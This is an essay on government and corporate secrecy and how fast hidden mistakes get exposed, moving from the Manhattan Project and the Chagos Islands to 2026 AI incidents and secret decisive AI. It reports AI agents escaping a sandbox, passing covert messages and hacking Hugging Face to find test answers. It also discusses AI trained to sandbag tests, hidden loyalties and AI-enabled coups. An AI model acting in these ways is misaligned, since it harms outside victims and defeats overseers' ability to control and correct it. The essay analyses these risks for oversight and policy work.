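The most dangerous acts disable the people who would correct them, which lengthens both E and R. In the 1990s Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori, secretly bribed judges, legislators and the owners of most of the main television channels. Exposure was still possible because he had not bribed one small cable channel, which in September 2000 broadcast a video of him paying a congressman. Fujimori was out of office within ten weeks.

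In *Democracy in America*, published after he toured the United States in the 1830s, Tocqueville wrote that it was a great privilege of the Americans to be "able to repair the faults they may commit". But he also wrote that a democracy can find the truth only through experience, and that many nations "may forfeit their existence" while they wait for the results of their errors. He later added that a democracy will prosper despite its bad laws if it can survive them long enough to change them. The Americans of his day could do this, partly because they had no powerful neighbours.

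Tocqueville expected democracies to recover well from their mistakes because few people in them had interests opposed to the majority's. Secrecy weakens this argument because the officials who would take the blame for a secret mistake have a strong interest in hiding it, and the public cannot learn from a mistake it does not know about.

### The Manhattan Project

By February 1945, the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, employed 120,000 people and had cost $1.2 billion, according to *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945). Most of the workers did not know what they were making. When three congressmen asked Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, about the project, he told them that he did not know its nature himself.

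Officials at first paid for the atomic bomb with money that Congress had voted for other purposes. In 1944 they asked for $800 million, and congressional leaders hid it in a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who traced the money, says in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that only seven or eight members of Congress knew about it. She found no floor debate on the item. The Speaker of the House later recalled that one of those members had told a reporter. The Speaker appealed to the reporter's patriotism, and the story never ran.

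Two members of Congress came close to investigating the Manhattan Project, the secret program to build the atomic bomb. Albert Engel, a Republican who hunted for waste in military spending, said he would demand an investigation unless the War Department told him more. Robert Patterson, the undersecretary of war, recommended showing him a rough breakdown of what the department had spent on land, housing and roads. A Senate committee on war spending, led by Harry Truman, wanted to visit the project's plant in Washington State. The department refused, and Truman dropped his inquiry at the request of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Truman learned what the project was for only when he became president in April 1945.

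*WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Aftergood, 2014) reports, from a declassified official history, that Manhattan Project security officers investigated more than 1,500 disclosures to unauthorized people, most of them apparently careless. In 1943, several Southern clergymen preached about the energy in uranium 235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless Bible college pamphlet. The public did not learn from these leaks that the government was building a bomb, but the Soviet Union learned of it from Klaus Fuchs and other spies.

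The Americans began building the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. According to the Department of Energy (2010), an Allied intelligence mission dispelled this fear in 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project that December because he saw no further need for it. Citizens could not ask whether the work should continue, or against whom the bomb might be used, because they did not know about the project.

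Officials did review the decision in private. Stimson briefed Truman fully on 25 April 1945, 103 days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Two days before the briefing, the general in charge of the project predicted that the bomb should be "a decisive factor" in ending the war sooner (Groves, 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). A committee that Stimson had chosen recommended using it on Japan without warning, and four leading scientists advised that they saw no acceptable alternative.

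Other scientists disagreed. On 17 July, the day after the first test, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and rejected them. They sent it through official channels, as the rules required. Groves held it until 1 August, and it reached Stimson's office while Truman was still abroad. Truman did not see it before American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki three days later. The two bombs had killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year.

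Truman announced the bomb within hours of the attack on Hiroshima. Six days later the government published Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official technical history, which reported that a group of five men had overseen policy on the bomb. On 1 August 1946 Truman signed a law that transferred the program from the army to a civilian commission. Congress took almost a year to respond to the disclosure, but only three weeks had passed between the first test and the attack on Hiroshima.

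| Decision | What later review could change | What it could not change |
|---|---|---|
| Bombing two cities | Whether to use the bomb again | The deaths |
| Developing the bomb | How many to build, and whether to seek international control | The knowledge that it worked |
| Army control | Who ran the program from 1947 | Choices the army had already made |
| Hidden spending | Future budgets | About $2 billion already spent |

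People who already knew the secret could respond much faster than Congress. On 10 August Truman ordered that nobody drop a third bomb without his express permission. A legislature that had learned of the project four days earlier could hardly have acted as quickly.

Earlier exposure probably would not have prevented the bombing of Hiroshima. Gallup found in August 1945 that 85% of Americans approved of the bombings, though by then people associated them with the end of the war and had no chance to compare them with a demonstration or a clearer offer of surrender terms. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was only a partial victory for openness, since it made almost all information about atomic weapons secret by default. It also cut off cooperation with Britain, which then secretly decided to build its own bomb.

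### The Chagos Islands

The Chagos Islands, in the Indian Ocean, were part of the British colony of Mauritius until 1965. The United States approached Britain in 1963 about a military base on Diego Garcia, the largest island, and wanted land without inhabitants, according to *Britain creates the new Colony of BIOT*. A joint survey in 1964 counted about 1,500 people, according to David Snoxell's *From the Capture of Ile de France to the Chagos Archipelago* in the Mauritius Times.

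In 1965 British ministers offered Mauritius independence on condition that it gave up the Chagos Islands, with £3 million in compensation, according to the Minority Rights Group. That November the government made the islands a separate colony, the British Indian Ocean Territory. It used an Order in Council, a decree under the monarch's historic powers that needs no vote in Parliament.

The plan for the base was a shallow secret. Britain announced in 1965 that the islands would be available for defence, and in 1966 it published an agreement giving the United States the use of them for at least 50 years. It did not disclose that, in return, the United States had cut $14 million from what Britain owed for its Polaris missiles. Officials also hid their plans for the inhabitants. Britain would have had to report to the United Nations on the welfare of a settled population, so officials described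 the islanders as migrant workers. *The Chagossians* reproduces a secret minute of October 1968 in which a Foreign Office lawyer wrote that Britain could "make up the rules as we go along".

By 1973 Britain had removed all the islanders, most of them to Mauritius and the Seychelles, where many lived in poverty. The *Washington Post* reported the evictions in September 1975, after an exposure lag of about ten years. The last islanders had been gone for two years by then. The report led to hearings in Congress, and in 1982 Britain agreed to pay £4 million in compensation, but the base stayed.

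The Chagos Islanders could in principle have gone home. In November 2000 the High Court ruled their exclusion unlawful, relying partly on official papers that had by then reached the archives. Ministers then allowed them to return to the outer islands but not to Diego Garcia. Hardly anyone could live on the outer islands without public money for houses and transport. In 2004 the government used another Order in Council to ban return. Two lower courts ruled against the ban, but in 2008 Britain's highest court upheld it by three votes to two.

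In February 2019 the International Court of Justice advised, in a non-binding opinion passed by 13 votes to one, that Britain had unlawfully separated the islands from Mauritius and should give them up as rapidly as possible. On 22 May 2025, half a century after the newspaper report, Britain signed a treaty recognizing Mauritian sovereignty. Britain would keep control of Diego Garcia for 99 years and pay £165 million a year for the first three years and £120 million a year after that, according to LBC's *Burnham wants progress on Chagos Islands deal by the end of year*. Mauritius could resettle the other islands. Even this correction would leave the base in place, and some islanders object that the two governments negotiated without them.

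The treaty has not taken effect. Donald Trump criticized it in January 2026, and by April Britain had paused the legislation needed to carry it out. The defence secretary, Wes Streeting, said in September that Britain could not go ahead without American support (Melley, *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos Islands*, 2026). The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) links the American change of position to quarrels over Greenland and Britain's refusal to let the United States attack Iran from the island. On 4 November the British and Mauritian prime ministers agreed to work on a shared plan by the end of the year. The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026) adds that Mauritius has warned it may go to court.

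The United States built the base after a secret bargain, and its president can now block a British attempt to undo part of that bargain. Meanwhile, the people with the most to gain from a return are dying. At one funeral in Mauritius, mourners scattered sand from the Chagos in the tomb of a man who had hoped to die on the islands, according to Dominican Republic Post's *UK-Mauritius Chagos sovereignty deal stalls amid fears of further delays* (2026).

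### Reversible secrets and open mistakes

Most exposed secret programs have been easier to stop than the base on Diego Garcia. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records, Obama banned the CIA's harsh interrogations, and Reagan's officials stopped selling arms to Iran. These programs had already done harm, but ending them prevented more. Defenders of secret government can fairly say that correcting a program late is often still worthwhile, and that few secret acts are as irreversible as the bombing of Hiroshima.

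A few irreversible acts may still account for most of the harm. Suppose 95 of a government's 100 secret programs do one unit of harm each before someone stops them, and the other five do 100 units each because nobody can reverse them. Those five would cause 84% of the total harm, so the successful correction of the other 95 would be a poor reason to trust the system.

Open debate can also lead to irreversible wrongs. In 1830 Congress publicly debated a bill to move Native American nations west of the Mississippi, and the House passed it by 102 votes to 97. Thousands of people died in the removals that followed. Tocqueville thought popular passion was especially dangerous in foreign affairs. He wrote that in the 1790s Americans sympathized so strongly with revolutionary France that only George Washington's firmness and popularity kept them out of a war with England. Publicity does not guarantee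 a good decision, but it gives opponents a chance to act in time. The removal bill would have failed if three of its supporters in the House had voted against it, whereas Parliament never voted on removing the Chagossians.

Disclosure is also irreversible, because a government can publish a secret later but cannot make an enemy forget it. This is a good reason for caution about publishing the design of a weapon or the date of an attack. It is a weaker reason for keeping a whole decision from every outsider, because people may then learn of the decision too late to act on it. Private review before the final step would avoid both problems if the reviewers were independent and had the power to delay that step. In 1945 Patterson suggested a much weaker arrangement, in which congressional leaders who already knew the secret would choose two senators and two congressmen of "outstanding discretion"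 to visit the atomic plants.

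## How secrets about advanced AI have come out so far

The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from almost everyone in Congress until the government used the bomb. Nobody knows whether a government could hide an advanced AI system that well, but AI companies have kept secrets, and some have become public. In 2026 several companies disclosed that their AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, had broken into other organizations' systems during training or tests. The table shows the time from the first known intrusion to the day the public heard of it.

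| Incident | Began | Public | Lag | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet from a closed test system | 26 May | 5 August | 71 days | OpenAI, at a conference |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 16 July | 5 days | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare statistics site | 18 June | September | At least 84 days | Australia's prime minister |
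| Anthropic's models break into three organizations | April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months | Anthropic |
| Google's model breaks into three companies | May | About 19 September | About 4 months | Google, after a newspaper asked |

### The attack on Hugging Face

The first two incidents in the table are connected. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ran its agents in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the events from the company's conference talk. On 8 May an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could write files to an internal server that stored software. Other agents found the files and began using the server to leave each other messages. On 26 May they used the server to reach the internet.

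Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal OpenAI team noticed this at the time. But in June the company began training a more persistent model with access to the same server. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server, and OpenAI deleted their messages and fixed the flaw they had been using. A week later agents got out through a different flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told KQED and others that the agents had reasoned Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test.

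Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, but Jurnalul's *Premieră nedorită* notes that it did not identify the model responsible. OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI admitted responsibility the following week. On 26 August it published a full report, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published independent findings. They found that more than 1,000 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, according to The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*.

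The public heard about the agents' attack on an outside victim within five days. The earlier escape onto the internet, which only OpenAI's staff had seen, took 71 days to come out, and it might have stayed secret if the agents had never attacked anyone. OpenAI had not released the model that did most of the damage. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) had warned that the most advanced systems would first exist inside the companies that built them, where outsiders know very little about how they are used.

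### How the other incidents came out

Most of the other disclosures followed outside pressure. Google confirmed its model's break-ins only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September about the intrusion of 18 June. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) reports that the site held only aggregate health statistics and that the government found no access to personal information. A hearing followed on 6 October.

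Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, but only after Hugging Face had made the subject news two weeks earlier. Meta then disclosed that one of its models had hacked a company during tests run by Irregular, the same contractor that had tested Google's model. In September OpenAI said that its agents had visited American government websites in unexpected ways. On the same day Transluce, an outside research lab, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. One exposure seems to have made the next more likely, because reporters and researchers then knew what to look for.

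### What these lags can show

Manifold Security, a company that sells protection against rogue AI agents, has listed 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Many government secrets have lasted far longer, for years or decades. But the list omits incidents that are still undisclosed, and because Manifold compiled it by 30 October 2026, it could not include any lag longer than 16 months.

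A lawsuit gives a rare hint of how many incidents go undisclosed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators of more than 80 (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). No court has tested this claim, and the larger figure is not a count of successful attacks. If it is right, only about a third of the incidents had become public. The median delay before disclosure would then be unknown for the full set, because fewer than half had been disclosed.

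Incidents can go unpublicized even when they affect outside organizations. Inc. Russia reports that California also says OpenAI had notified dozens of organizations that its agents had got into their systems, and that most of these cases had received no publicity. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says the suit singles out one company for a problem the whole industry shares. The number of incidents depends heavily on what counts as one. Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

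Disclosures can also leave out a lot. Only 24% of the cases on Manifold's list came with a full account of the cause, and only 12% with the exact model and version.

A classified government program would probably stay secret for longer than these incidents did. Nobody planned the break-ins, and the companies may not have known about them for part of the time, so the delays before disclosure may reflect slow detection as well as secrecy. A government that wanted to hide an AI system would run it on isolated computers, choose staff with clearances and threaten leakers with prison. If the system worked as intended, it might never give outsiders a reason to investigate. The company incidents are good evidence that AI accidents with outside victims tend to come out within months, but weak evidence about how long a government could hide a system that harms nobody until the government uses it.

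### Leaks about governments' use of AI

The best-documented recent leak about a state's use of AI concerns Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*, reported that the unit had been storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers since 2022. The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and from Israeli intelligence. Some of the sources in the unit said the recordings had helped to prepare air strikes. Microsoft said it had not known what kind of data the unit was storing.

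An Israeli military unit's use of Microsoft's technology stayed secret for about three years, until the *Guardian* reported it in 2025. Microsoft had reviewed its work for the Israeli military earlier that year and found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza. After the report, it hired a law firm to look again, and on 25 September, 50 days after the report, it cut off the unit's access to some storage and AI services. Its president, Brad Smith, said the reporters' sources had information that the company could not obtain, because it does not read its customers' data.

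The correction came from a supplier, not a government. The unit had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the report, and Israel did not announce any change in its surveillance. The leak also depended on the involvement of a foreign company, where some employees had not chosen to work for Israeli intelligence and some were openly protesting the contract. In the leak formula, using Microsoft raised both the number of people who knew something and the chance that each would talk. A government that owned its servers and models would avoid both increases.

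Reporters have exposed some American military uses of AI faster. In February 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the armed forces had used Claude, Anthropic's model, in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, six weeks earlier. The report appeared during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and the dispute soon became public. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The public learned a lot about the contract's terms but very little about what Claude did in the raid.

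### Whistleblower laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents at companies that build the most advanced AI models. These employees may report a concern if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. Large companies must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it. Employees can sue if they suffer retaliation.

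SB 53 does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper, nor does it cover contractors, the source of several of the best-known intelligence leaks. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would give little protection to an engineer worried about a lawful military program. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but a loss of control generally counts only if it kills or injures someone. The attack on Hugging Face therefore probably did not have to be reported.

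New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It has no whistleblower section, so employees must rely on the state's general labour law. The European Union gives workers more protection, and since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has covered those who report breaches of the AI Act. They can report internally or to an authority, which normally has three months to respond, and may go public if nobody acts or if the danger is imminent. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the directive does not change the rules on classified information.

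US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who tell regulators or Congress about dangers to national security or public safety, and would stop companies from using contracts to silence them. Congress does not appear to have passed it. None of these laws gives anyone a right to publish classified information, so a person with a clearance who objects to a secret AI program still has only the official channels that served earlier leakers poorly.

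Staff have also tried to warn the public without revealing secrets. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking companies to let them raise concerns openly. During the Pentagon dispute, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March 2026 over the company's own agreement with the Pentagon. She said that surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human authorization had deserved more deliberation. Such protests can make a deep secret shallower by showing outsiders that people close to the work are worried, but they seldom supply facts that a court or legislature could act on.

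### What followed the disclosures

OpenAI changed its behaviour quickly after disclosing its agents' visits to government websites. The next day it announced a pause in training its most advanced models. It then held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. In November it agreed to let four outside groups examine its internal systems, although Inc. Russia reports that it can still withhold material and that one of the groups, Apollo Research, may study only models agreed in advance. These are real corrections, but OpenAI made them voluntarily and can reverse them. It had also missed a chance to correct the problem in May, when only its own staff knew about it.

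Governments have mostly asked for information and promises. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 29 September, 75 days after Hugging Face's announcement, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. California's suit could lead to a sanction, but the state is asking for only $2,500 from each of two defendants per violation. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which would matter less than a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models.

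### AI in the November 2026 midterms

Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress on 3 November, but the AI incidents probably had little to do with it. CBS News (2026) found in its exit polls that voters were mainly reacting to the economy and Trump. Adam Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan said AI came last among the issues that drove votes, at 1%.

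Voters did care about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that more than half of voters called them a major factor in their vote, though not the most important one. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of these were in Ohio.

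Most of this opposition concerned local costs. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their community. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills, while 13% expressed broad distrust of AI or the industry. People can see a data centre and read their electricity bill without a leak. As with earlier security abuses, voters had much less reason to base their vote on a hacked company or a foreign statistics website.

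The election may still affect what the public learns. Hashim (2026) argues in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the election may decide AI law, although AI did not determine the result, and expects Congress to require testing and approval of the most powerful models. That expectation is optimistic, since Trump can veto a bill and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, where Democrats will have about 55. Congressional oversight requires neither the president's signature nor 60 votes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that House Democrats have already asked five companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, and from January their committees will be able to issue subpoenas.

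The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), also expects Congress to examine how the armed forces use AI in planning and the limits on that use. Committees would probably hear much of the evidence in private, so Sagar's objection to secret oversight would still apply.

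## Whether later correction would be soon enough for decisive AI

Most of the AI accidents of 2026 became public within months, and the companies could still fix what had gone wrong. Decisive AI would leave much less time for correction. The term means a system that would let whoever controls it gain lasting power over rivals at home or abroad. As far as the public knows, nobody has built one, and experts disagree about whether or when anyone will. If someone built one in secret, the public would have to find out and respond before those in control became too powerful to overrule.

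### Reasons to think there would be time

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has considerable trust in American institutions. In *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would take charge of developing superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, by 2027 or 2028. He thought this regrettable but necessary. He argued that the armed forces could already seize power if they wanted to, but that laws, courts and habits, such as generals' refusal to follow illegal orders, prevent it. These checks, he wrote, have "withstood the test of hundreds of years". *Podcast Summary*, a digest of his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, quotes him as saying that they have also held "through crazy technological revolutions".

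American presidents have controlled nuclear weapons for more than 80 years, and none has used them to stay in office. But with any earlier technology, a president who wanted to seize power would have needed thousands of people to help. Aschenbrenner recognizes that AI could change this. He writes in a footnote that the head of a company with superintelligence could stage a coup without his employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he adds that a dictator with a perfectly obedient robot army would no longer have to fear coups or popular rebellions. The same would be true of an elected president with such an army.

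Aschenbrenner does not rely on later correction alone. He notes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, says the country probably shouldn't repeat that, and suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's key officials.

The size of such a project is a better reason for optimism. Aschenbrenner expects its computers to cost about a trillion dollars and use 100 gigawatts of electricity, and he thinks Congress would have to vote for the money. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that the United States could hide a race to superintelligence from China, because China could monitor energy use, infrastructure, supply chains and researchers' activity.

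These signs would reveal that the project existed, but not what its AI could do. As on the Manhattan Project, most workers might not know what they were building, and Aschenbrenner expects a core research team of only a few hundred people at a secure site. Stix and colleagues add that a company might make very rapid progress by improving its software, without buying the extra hardware that outsiders could notice. A large data centre therefore makes the secret shallow, but citizens could still be unaware of the most important fact, which is how capable the AI had become.

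Slow AI progress would give voters and legislators more time, and it might prevent any system from becoming decisive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI improved gradually, other countries could develop their own systems and keep up. Competing developers at home could also watch one another. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that rival projects have the expertise and the incentive to expose each other's malpractice, though competition may also tempt them to neglect safety.

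AI might also make overseers faster. *Rapid fire governance* proposes giving Congress its own AI agents, with access to every input, output and chain of reasoning of the executive's agents, which is more material than any human committee could read. Congress could also quickly suspend payments for the executive's computing if it found unconstitutional behaviour. But Congress would need the access and equally capable AI before the dispute began, and a president who planned to misuse AI would have strong reasons to refuse both.

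### Reasons to think there would not

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also used to work at OpenAI, argued the opposite in 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guesses that the public typically hears of an advanced AI capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects companies to lengthen this gap once they have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Publicity could bring a backlash, spur on competitors or lead the government to shut the project down. Meanwhile, the company would be using its AGI to build still more powerful systems.

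Only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the AI was trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks this group would most likely end up, without realizing it, with superhuman AI that did not have the goals they intended. If the AI did obey them, they would hold unprecedented power.

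His account of whistleblowing gives reason to doubt that leaks would be enough. If a company hid AGI from the president and an employee talked, the White House might shut the project down. So the company would tell the president early and ask for help in keeping the technology from China. When somebody later blew the whistle, the president's first thought would be "Traitor!" He could help discredit the leak, and probably nobody else in government could stop the project without his approval. The public would learn the secret, but the official best able to act on it would already be supporting the company.

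The prospect of a trial normally discourages abuse, but it might even make things worse when leaders can escape trial by staying in power, because it gives them a reason to stay. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who worry that if they share power, a court may try them for earlier reckless decisions, and who ask their AI how to avoid this.

Kokotajlo admits that much of this is guesswork. He says he would be glad to be wrong about secrecy. Secrecy might be impossible if, for example, AGI had to learn from millions of interactions with customers.

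Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from an assumption that supporters of an AI race already make, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, the few people who controlled it would have the same advantage over everybody else in their own country. A country in a race would also have to develop it "quickly, in secret, and without public input". Even if the United States could not hide the project from China, as they believe, it could still hide it from its own citizens, because a foreign intelligence service can collect evidence that voters never see.

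Stix and colleagues explain why even a company's own staff might not know enough to object. A company could give a new system to everyone, to selected teams or only to its leaders, and if only the leaders had access, hardly anybody could hold them to account. Faster progress would add to the problem. If algorithms now become three times as efficient each year and AI researchers raised this to nine times, the company would make a year's progress in six months. It might replace a system before anyone had finished testing it.

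Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could replace the soldiers, officials and workers who can now restrain leaders by disobeying orders or disclosing them. Even a dictator depends on these people, but AI replacements could be loyal to one person. AI would not have to replace the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

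The same paper describes how leaders could deceive outside overseers. They could tell an AI system to underperform on tests so that it seemed harmless, or to build a hidden loyalty to them into its successors. Auditors with weaker AI might not notice. Developers could train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, which would restore some of the protection that human staff provide. But they would have to do this before a leader wanted to break the law, and Davidson and his co-authors concede that a powerful leader might remove many such safeguards.

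### How soon insiders would talk

The leak formula gives a rough idea of whether insiders would expose such a project in time. The table shows the chance of at least one leak within a year, based on each person's yearly chance of leaking in Grimes's cases.

| People who know | PRISM (4 in a million) | FBI forensics (245 in a million) | FBI forensics, counting only the 28 hair analysts (4,400 in a million) |
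|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 1.2% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 22% | 99% |

For a group of 50, the estimate based on 28 analysts may be the fairest, because both count only people close to the secret. On that estimate, the chance of a leak would be only 20% within a year, and between 5% and 15% over Kokotajlo's three to nine months.

Automation would lower these figures. Suppose 1,000 people understand the project at the start of the year, each with an annual leak chance of 245 in a million, and AI steadily replaces all but 50 of them by the end. The chance of a leak that year would be 12%, compared with 22% if all 1,000 stayed, and nearly three-quarters of the remaining risk would come in the first six months. Former employees could still talk later, but only about older systems.

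Responding to a leak takes time, and AI may keep improving in the meantime. Suppose the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a person would need, doubles every four months. The next table applies this pace to delays in earlier cases.

| Delay | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft restricts Unit 8200 after a news report | 50 days | 1.3 times |
| OpenAI discloses that its agents had reached the internet | 71 days | 1.5 times |
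| The Pentagon answers a complex records request, on average | 200 days | 3 times |
| Congress takes the atomic bomb from the army after Hiroshima | Almost a year | 8 times |
| One congressional election to the next | 2 years | 64 times |
| A British public inquiry, on average | Just over 3 years | More than 500 times |

If the length of task that AI systems can complete on their own doubles every four months, it doubles six times in the two years between elections. Systems that could do a day's work just after one election would be followed by systems that could do about three months' work by the next. Being able to do longer tasks does not translate directly into power, and nobody knows what task length, if any, would make a system decisive. The pace could also change. Task length would grow fourfold between elections if it doubled once a year, and about 4,000-fold if it doubled every two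 months.

A leak and the government's response to it must both come before the project's leaders become impossible to overrule. Suppose that happens one year after the secret begins, and that 1,000 people know the secret, each with a 245 in a million chance of leaking it a year. If the government could respond within two months, as the FBI did when it ended COINTELPRO, the chance of a leak early enough for it to act in time would be 18%. If it needed a full year, the chance would be zero.

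### Assumptions that could change the result

If each of the project's 50 insiders had a 245-in-a-million chance of leaking in a year, the project would reach even odds of exposure within that year only if the group grew to about 2,800 people or each person's chance of leaking rose to about 1.4%. The higher leak chance is easy to imagine, because AI researchers have often protested in public and a plan to take over the country would probably alarm them more than misleading hair analysis alarmed the FBI's staff. If each of the 50 had a 5% chance of talking, the chance that at least one would talk within the year would be about 90%. But leaders who foresaw this would choose people who agreed with them.

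More time would do little to make a leak likely from so small a group, which would need 57 years to reach even odds at the lower leak rate. A group of 1,000 would need less than three years, so slow progress and a large workforce are much more reassuring together than either is alone.

The formula also leaves out other ways the project could be exposed. Victims might notice an attack, as Hugging Face did, or a new president might find the project in the files. These could make exposure considerably more likely, although victims can raise the alarm only after an attack.

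The most important assumption is that one small group could gain a decisive lead. If several developers stayed roughly level, or if AI never became powerful enough to overcome an army, correction would never become impossible. Later review could then work about as well, or as badly, as it has for other secret programs.

### Proposals to shorten the delay

Kokotajlo would rely less on leaks and require companies to report. Once a company's AI reached a set score on certain tests, the company would publish the best results of its internal systems. It would give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would also publish its case that the public was safe, which employees could criticize without asking permission. He is less confident in these measures than in the argument for openness.

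With monthly reports, exposure would take about a month and would not depend on anyone's conscience. But the company would run the tests and could leave a system off the list, and outside researchers cannot study a system they have never heard of. A secret military project might also be exempt, as much government work already is under the AI laws of California and the European Union. Stix and colleagues suggest sharing critical information only with selected people, including cleared staff and relevant government agencies, which would protect legitimate secrets better. But if the president's circle controlled the AI, the agencies receiving the information might answer to the people who most needed oversight.

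Outside evaluators working inside a company, like those OpenAI has agreed to admit, could find systems that the company had failed to report. According to Forethought, auditors looking for hidden loyalties need to examine a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the code that trained it and a record of every change. They also need permission to report what they find to someone outside the company. Otherwise, a few more people will know the secret, but they can do little to expose it. As a simple safeguard, evaluators could state publicly each month whether they had seen everything they asked for. This would reveal no technology, and outsiders could take a missing statement as a sign that something was wrong.

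Legislators could also better protect insiders who come to them. A stronger law would stop agencies from revoking a complainant's security clearance, cover AI companies' contractors, and let insiders reach members of both parties without going through the president's appointees. But protection might not be enough when few people know. If it made each of 50 insiders ten times as likely to talk, raising each one's yearly chance of leaking from 245 to 2,450 in a million, the chance of any disclosure within a year would still be only about 12%.

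If the law required officials to notify Congress when an AI system passed a certain threshold, disclosure would not depend on one brave employee. Officials might break the law, as the CIA's long silence about its plan for kill teams suggests they can. But the project's lawyers and managers would at least be accountable if they kept quiet, whereas whistleblower protection leaves them free to do so.

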